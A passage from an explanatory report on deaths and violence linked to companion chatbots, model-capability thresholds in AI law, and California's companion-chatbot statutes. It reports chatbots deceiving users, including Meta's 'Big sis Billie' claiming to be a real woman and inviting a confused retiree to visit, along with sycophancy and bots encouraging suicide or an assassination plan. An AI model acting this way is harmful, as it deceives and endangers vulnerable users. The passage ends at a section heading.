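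Douglas also thought it was fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model, which OpenAI could switch off. Publishing its parameters, as the campaigner proposed, would remove that option.

### What later models changed

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less validating and to push back against delusional ideas, and released an update in October 2025 that was meant to help it recognize distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation. GPT-5 also showed a clear improvement in tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, except in its replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

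Such results can go out of date quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025, its helpful behavior outweighed its harmful behavior by about ten to one. An August test with the same opening messages had found roughly the reverse. OpenAI had apparently changed the model in between without changing its name.

In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Users could now pick a personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

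When OpenAI retired GPT-4o a few months later, it said that feedback from people who liked the model had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company had replaced GPT-4o with models that reasoned better, then made them warmer because some people preferred GPT-4o.

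## Deaths and violence linked to chatbots

Some people have killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, and one man went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow after confiding in his chatbot. The models in five well-known cases from 2021 to 2025 range from one with 6 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and the quality of the evidence also varies widely.

| Case | Model | Main evidence | Outcome in court |
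|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, 2023 | Chai's GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Chat logs and his widow's account | None reported |
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 2021 | Replika, size not public | A judge's findings | Nine years' custody |
| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Character.AI's own model, size not public | Chat excerpts and his mother's lawsuit | Settled, no admission of liability |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, 2025 | Meta's chatbot, version not public | The full transcript | None reported |
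| Adam Raine, 2025 | GPT-4o, size not public | His parents' lawsuit | No verdict reported |

### The Belgian man and Chai

The Belgian, a father of two in his thirties, had become very anxious about climate change. He talked for six weeks with Eliza, Chai's default persona, and then killed himself. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), the original newspaper report, said the chatbot used ChatGPT technology. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* identifies the model as GPT-J, which is far smaller.

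La Libre's reporters read the chat logs. According to The Markup (2023), the man came to believe that Eliza could solve the climate crisis and raised the idea of sacrificing himself if it agreed to look after the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, Eliza replied that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot confirm his widow's conviction that he would still be alive without Eliza.

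Chai responded by adding a help message to conversations about suicide, but Vice reporters could still get harmful replies from the app. A co-founder told Vice that GPT-J was not to blame, because Chai had made the model more emotional, fun and engaging. This explanation puts the responsibility on the company's training. The model's weakness may also have contributed, since a more capable model might have recognized that a man offering to sacrifice himself was in danger.

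### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

Police arrested Chail in the castle grounds on Christmas Day 2021, about three weeks after he joined Replika on 2 December. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had the idea of killing Queen Elizabeth II earlier that year, before he became psychotic. He applied for military and police jobs to get closer to her, and bought a crossbow on 9 November. Gizmodo, by contrast, described him as a man whose chatbot girlfriend encouraged him to assassinate the Queen, and reported a prosecution claim that he had not decided to act until he told the chatbot about his thoughts.

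Chail created a Replika companion called Sarai a year before ChatGPT came out. Replika offered erotic role-play at the time, and within a week Sarai had suggested a romantic role-play. When he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December it told him he could go after his target earlier than planned, but it had also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, then agreed that they would be united in death.

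Chail told police that he gave up his plan because he remembered what Sarai had said about living, and Hilliard accepted this. The chatbot may therefore have both strengthened his resolve and helped end the attempt. Both effects are possible if a program answers every message affectionately but is inconsistent about the plan.

Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought Sarai's support might have influenced Chail. One considered him particularly vulnerable to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard found that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. The judge sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital, with five more years on licence. Replika's maker was not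 a party to the case, and the judge's remarks include no response from it.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot was designed mainly for sexual role-play but presented itself as a friend, a partner and a psychotherapist. She also said that Character.AI had few ways to protect her son or alert an adult.

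In one chat excerpt published by The New York Times, the chatbot wrote that it would not let Sewell hurt himself or leave it. In their last exchange, it asked him to come home to it as soon as possible. The lawsuit treated this as encouraging him to kill himself, but the words alone do not establish that. A model playing a fantasy lover could have produced them without connecting them to his earlier messages about suicide.

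Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit, but said it prominently tells users its characters are not real people and had introduced safeguards for children. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the suit also named because of its ties to the company, agreed to settle. Associated Press (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

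### Character.AI's restrictions, bankruptcy and sale

In October 2025, before the settlements, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban restricted who could use the personas but did not weaken the model behind them.

A year later, the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. Those assets included users' chats, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), they claimed that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

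Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which belongs to a fund run by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction with an offer of over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. The sale excludes minors' accounts and data, 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports, though this protects only the minors whom the company can identify. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that a Delaware court was due to consider the deals on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves them, the characters will stay online under a new owner.

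### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) reports the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. In March 2025 he set out for New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and took for a real woman. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

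Meta had designed the persona itself. In 2023, with the model and television star Kendall Jenner, it introduced Billie as a supportive older sister who gave advice. Meta dropped that version within a year but kept a variant, which had a blue check mark beside its name and the letters "AI" in smaller type underneath.

The transcript is only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", and the chatbot, Billie, began to flirt. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romance. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, the chatbot assured him that it was. It invited him over and gave him a door code and its address, 123 Main Street.

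The chatbot's role is better documented here than in the other cases because the transcript shows it inviting him and claiming to be real. His daughter thinks he probably would not have gone without that claim. He could have fallen on any trip, but he was on this one because a chatbot had invited him. The deception did not require sophisticated reasoning, since a few scripted sentences would have had the same effect.

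Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meeting in person. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children, but it did not change those that allowed romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar.

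### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o, a far more capable model than Chai's. According to Carrier Management (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. Fortune (2025) reports that they blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and its sycophancy.

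The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because the company released it about two weeks after he died. But he could have used the late-March version, which was probably also too sycophantic.

OpenAI first expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the safety training degrade. In its later answer to the court, it denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections in violation of its terms. The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and give dangerous information in another.

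The Raines filed their suit in San Francisco. By December 2026, a court there was coordinating 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general had sued separately that October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

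Many of the private suits make similar allegations about GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI designed the model to keep Alice Carrier engaged and that its false empathy led her to trust it before she killed herself. According to Fortune (2025), another suit alleges that Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o.

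Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, blames ChatGPT for convincing the boy that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, the chatbot may have done harm less through affection than by giving the boy's despair a philosophical justification. A model like GPT-J would have struggled to sustain such a justification.

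### A newer model in a school laptop

A lawsuit filed against Google in November 2026 concerns a Gemini model much stronger than GPT-4o. The family of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called "Emma" in court papers, alleges that Gemini convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. She survived. Her school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and her father intervened as she was writing a suicide note.

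Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) notes that Emma's heavy use began in December 2025, the month Google released Gemini 3 Flash. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, Gemini appeared in Google search on her school laptop. She had not looked for a companion. The lawyers also allege that Google's executives knew the new model was the company's most dangerous yet.

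No court had ruled on these claims when the case became public. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has since moved to federal court. If the allegations are true, the chatbot's high capability and lack of a companion persona were not enough to keep Emma safe.

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

The Belgian man's chat logs show that a model with 6 billion parameters can encourage a suicidal person, and Chail's show that a chatbot from 2021 can approve of an assassination plot. These cases establish that a model doesn't have to be advanced to play a part in grave harm, but they can't show how often this happens or which models are most dangerous.

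Ranking chatbots by the number of deaths linked to them can put them in the wrong order, because some have far more users than others. Suppose reporters link 5 deaths in a year to a companion app with 5 million users, and 80 to a general assistant with 800 million. The assistant is linked to 16 times as many deaths, but its rate is 0.1 per million users, compared with 1 per million for the companion app.

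Even the rates would not settle the matter. Chai had around 5 million users in 2023, according to Newser's *Widow Blames Husband's Death on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, close to the world average, there would be 500 deaths a year even if the app had no effect. If a tenth of those people had told a chatbot how they felt, there would be 50 distressing chat logs. If the app contributed to 10 suicides and prevented 20 others, the 10 deaths might lead to lawsuits, but the 20 survivors would be almost impossible to identify.

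Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion app, while many people use ChatGPT only for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. Lawyers and journalists also look harder for cases involving famous companies, so the 33 suits against OpenAI are weak evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Chai.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in the definition could change the totals substantially.

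These people were not necessarily in crisis because of ChatGPT. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful.

Journalists and doctors have found far fewer cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine that led to hospital stays and three that ended in death. In Denmark, Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because chatbot use appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the doctor asks. The study also had no comparison group, and people whose delusions are getting worse may use chatbots more.

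### Do newer models respond better?

A Texas couple named Nelson sued OpenAI over their son's fatal overdose. The company replied that he had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that newer models are better, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*. But progress may not have been steady. The lawsuit alleges that versions before GPT-4o sometimes refused the son's questions about drugs, while GPT-4o gave him more direct guidance, eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports.

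Tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Keeman and Keeman support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o. GPT-5 behaved less harmfully towards simulated users with delusions, and GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis.

GPT-5 also reasons better than GPT-4o, so these comparisons cannot show what caused the improvement. A comparison between two versions of GPT-5 is more informative. OpenAI tested the August 2025 release and an October update on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, and counted how often each replied the way OpenAI wanted.

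| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 77% | 91% |

Better reasoning is unlikely to explain a jump from 27% to 92% within two months and a single model generation. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians and trained the model specifically for such conversations. OpenAI also wrote the test and defined the right answers, so the scores may overstate the improvement. But Kirgis and colleagues also found a large improvement in GPT-5 between August and October.

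Tests of other companies' models had similar results. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) ran eight models through 16 simulated conversations in which a user became increasingly delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the replies that called for one, though results varied widely between models. The paper concludes that scaling up models does not by itself make them safe.

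Reasoning may still help a model apply its safety training. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through written safety rules before they answer, and in September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to these models because they followed the rules more consistently. A model also has to recognize a disguised or indirect statement about suicide before it can respond well, and the Belgian man's chatbot apparently failed to recognize one. But most of the improvement from August to October 2025 seems to have come from deciding what the model should do in a crisis and training it to do that.

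Most of these tests are far shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits. The simulated users in Kirgis's and Keeman's tests sent at most 20 messages, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for about seven months. A model that passes these tests could still fail somebody like Emma after thousands of messages, especially if its safety training becomes less effective as a conversation gets longer.

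## What a limit on capability would remove

The model behind the Belgian man's Chai chatbot took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. The best-known legal thresholds for advanced AI are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, about 700 times as much, and 10²⁶ in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Each law imposes duties on companies that train models above its threshold, but neither forbids the training.

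### Thresholds that trigger duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Its heaviest duties also depend on a company's size. Lawfare puts the cutoff at $500 million in annual revenue and notes that startups dispute how much this spares them. Chai, with a little over $100 million, would fall below the cutoff however large a model it trained.

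Legislators use compute because a company can estimate it before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, which is a good reason to attach duties to a compute threshold rather than a ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing, whereas a cap would forbid the model. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above its threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it, partly on the basis of how many people use it. A very popular companion model could in principle be designated on that basis.

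A fixed threshold also applies to more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic that treated 10²⁵ FLOP as the frontier. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

For charismatic personas, the bigger problem is that persona training uses almost no compute. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is

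$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. In the open character training experiments, each small model wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and dialogues and then trained on them. If each had about 1,000 tokens, that step would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model. Pre-training a model of that size on as much text as Meta used takes more than a million times as much. A regulator who looked only at total compute could not tell whether a company had made its model loving, sycophantic or neither.

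### Proposals to block or slow stronger models

In late 2026 several proposals went beyond duties. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier.

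The last two would limit capability directly. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. Pacing would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

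These limits would slow progress without stopping it, and Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development while the United States seeks an agreement with China, but even that would leave today's chatbots in use.

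*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would also let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main power over stronger models |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A federal agency could limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them |
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
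| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a capability limit, because "inputs" could include compute. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

All these proposals mainly address other dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,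 according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

California's law uses the same figures, but the harm must come from a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a companion app contributed to 60 suicides in a year, those would be 60 separate incidents. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules have a similar gap. They would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot is not a third party. Someone the user attacked would be a third party, but a court might well decide that the attack was the user's action, not the model's.

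In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from ordinary negligence claims, the kind that bereaved families rely on when they sue. Preserving this liability would help after somebody has been hurt, whatever the size of the model.

### Where the models in the cases fall

GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

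$$C \approx 6 \times (6 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

The other figures in the table are the ones Hackenburg and colleagues used in their political persuasion experiments. Meta published the size of its Llama models and the amount of text they trained on. OpenAI did not publish this information for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so the figures for those two models are outside estimates.

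| Model | Where it was used | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Chai, including the Belgian case | 1.4 × 10²² | No | No |
| Llama, 8 billion | Training a small model to persuade | 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama, 70 billion | The month-long relationship trial | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4o | Adam Raine's conversations, most spiral personas | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
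| GPT-4.5 | Political persuasion experiments | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The models behind Replika, Character.AI and "Big sis Billie" are harder to classify because the companies have not published the models' sizes. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika was almost certainly below both thresholds in 2021, since GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Chai's later models are probably below them too. A model with 24 billion parameters would have to train on about 69 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

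The persuasion researchers list GPT-3.5-turbo at roughly 20 billion parameters, while Chai assumed 175 billion for GPT-3.5 in the earlier comparison. If the lower figure is right for the version Chai tested, its small chatbots beat a model that was not very much larger than they were.

A hard cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have left every model in the table available except GPT-4.5, which is not linked to any of the deaths. A cap at 10²⁵ would also have removed GPT-4o, so Adam Raine would not have talked to it and the spiral personas would not have spread from it. But OpenAI could still have given a smaller model the same manner, and nobody knows whether that model would have had the same effect.

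### A worked estimate

Political persuasion is the one kind of influence for which researchers have measured both the effect of compute and the effect of training. Suppose that a political campaign uses GPT-4.5, and a very strict law forces it to switch to the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The difference in compute, in powers of ten, is

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{2.1 \times 10^{26}}{7.5 \times 10^{23}}\right) \approx 2.4$$

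Across all the models in the experiments, each tenfold increase added 1.59 points of opinion change. The law would therefore reduce the campaign's effect by about 3.9 points. But the researchers' reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. If the campaign did the same, it would recover about 3 of the 3.9 points, and the law would reduce its effect by less than one point.

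The legal thresholds are far less strict than this imaginary law. If they were caps, the same trend would predict smaller losses.

| Largest model allowed (FLOP) | Loss compared with GPT-4.5 (points) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 7.5 × 10²³ (the small Llama) | 3.9 |

These numbers are not forecasts. Given the margin of error on the trend alone, switching to the small Llama could lose anywhere from 2.6 to 5.2 points. Among models that companies had trained themselves, including GPT-4.5, each tenfold increase in compute added only 0.32 points. At that rate the loss would be about 0.8 points, and training could more than make up for it. The researchers also guessed the compute for GPT-4.5 by multiplying an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested a ratio of about that size.

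The measured effects support a similar conclusion. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, about 4.5 more than the small Llama did before its extra training and 1.5 more than it did afterwards, though the two models' figures come from different experiments.

What the law allows the campaign's rivals to do also matters. Without a limit, a campaign could use the reward model on GPT-4.5 as well. This added 0.63 points to commercial models on average, so GPT-4.5 would still be about 1.5 points ahead of the trained small Llama. The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP that covered every use of a model would prohibit it. The small Llama might not gain 3 points from a weaker reward model.

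The estimate applies only to opinions measured after a single paid conversation. The trend among the ten uniformly trained models predicts that a model with GPT-J's compute would shift opinions by about 2.5 points, less than a third of the largest Llama's effect. So GPT-J would probably be poor at political persuasion. It still kept Chai's users talking, and one man confided in it for six weeks. Limits on compute may reduce persuasion by argument much more than they reduce attachment, but no experiment has measured how attachment changes with model size.

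### What stronger systems could add

The persuasion experiments give some support to proponents of a limit. Larger models were more persuasive, and a developer who can make a small model more persuasive can usually do something similar with a large one.

Their best argument, though, is about abilities that these experiments did not test. A small chatbot can plead with a user who says goodbye, but a more capable system could notice that he had not opened the app for three days, email him, mention the job interview he was worried about and offer to book his train. It could plan this over weeks and change its approach if he did not respond. It could also coordinate many conversations, for example by learning from one person how to approach her colleagues. The number of conversations is not in itself an advantage of capable systems, because anyone can run thousands of copies of a small model,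 and more cheaply than a large one.

The spiral personas lacked such abilities and depended on their users to act for them. A system that could do this work itself would not need to find devoted users first. Post-training can make an 8-billion-parameter model warmer or more argumentative, but is much less likely to enable the model to run a campaign for months. If this kind of influence becomes common, a limit on capability could prevent far more of it than the worked estimate suggests. This argument is about what such systems could do, and nobody has measured how many people they would influence.

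Slower progress would also give researchers time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality so often that a careful study could be out of date when it appeared. Amodei's waiting period would not help much with this problem, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities and restricts only their use in improving future models. It would not have delayed OpenAI's release of the sycophantic update in April 2025.

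### What would remain, and what might get worse

Old models would still be available after a limit on new ones. Anyone can download the parameters of open models such as GPT-J and the Llama models, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many small open models can run on a laptop. A company or an individual could start from one of them to build a manipulative companion. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of companion apps would be outside it.

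Weaker models may also give people worse information. A person who trusts a charming chatbot about her medication is better off if its answers are accurate, and in the Oxford experiment GPT-4o stayed more accurate than the smaller models even after warmth training. However, in the persuasion experiments the larger models' advantage in accuracy disappeared among commercial models, which limits this objection.

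GPT-5 also responded more safely than GPT-4o to people in crisis, so a freeze on new models in the summer of 2025 would have kept the more dangerous model in service for longer. OpenAI could still have retrained GPT-4o for such conversations, as it later retrained GPT-5. A sensible limit would exempt this kind of safety work. Parekh reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait still allows the company to use the new model for safety and security research.

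The most important objection for charismatic personas is that companies that cannot compete on intelligence may compete harder on charm, as in the example of the diet supplement. This pressure already exists, since OpenAI set a target for daily users and made its newer models warmer without any legal limit. Anthropic responded differently after its delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. But this is only one company, which acted voluntarily and has a reputation for safety to protect. A companion app that earns its money from long conversations would have less reason to do the same.

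A capability limit therefore seems more useful against future systems that can act by themselves than against the chatbots in the documented cases. A limit low enough to affect those chatbots would have to rule out models that people have been downloading for years.

### Persuasion in the laboratories' own rules

Some AI companies have rules that can hold back a model if it becomes too capable in a dangerous area. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether persuasion should be one of these areas.

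The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three areas. In the revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework reserves these categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Severe harm is defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

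If persuasiveness depends heavily on post-training and instructions, rules about conduct may work better than a capability threshold. But restrictions on campaigners don't stop a company from training its own product to please people. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after the revision. The old category would probably not have caught this problem either, because it covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs, whereas the updated model agreed with whatever they already believed.

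Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, causing harm on a severe scale. The company added the threshold because its research had identified ways generative AI can manipulate people, and it wanted to test for them before they led to serious harm.

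This threshold depends on a model's effect on people, not its compute, so a small model with a very effective persona could in principle reach it. The result would depend on the persona tested, since a plain assistant might pass where a devoted companion built on the same model would fail. The threshold also concerns large-scale misuse, so a chatbot that slowly makes a few lonely users more dependent would be unlikely to reach it. It does not bind the makers of other companion apps.

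European rules narrow the difference between the two companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that developers of the largest models must assess. OpenAI and Google have both signed it, so OpenAI has to consider manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories. The duty starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which would cover a new model on the scale of GPT-4o but not one like the model Chai used in 2023.

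## Rules on how companion chatbots behave

California's law on companion chatbots sets no threshold for training compute, so it applies equally to a chatbot running on a leading model and to one like Chai's, which ran on a 6-billion-parameter model in 2023. New York, China and the European Union also have rules on conduct that apply regardless of model size.

### California's two laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

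Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They also need a published protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users in crisis to a hotline. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

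SB 243 is in force, but without what may have been its most important provision. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Chai had built its reward models to increase use of its app.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for children named after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies, from July 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing any of the following with users under 18, among other things:

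- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can talk to the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Memory of past conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or materially changed chatbot. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably count as a material change.

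Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 2,000 children could cost $10 million, roughly a tenth of Chai's annual revenue. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. The law requires independent audits, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032.

SB 1119 may leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors without saying when, and new California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Unless another law changes this, the three-hour reminder for minors would end six months before the new protections start.

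### New York's two laws

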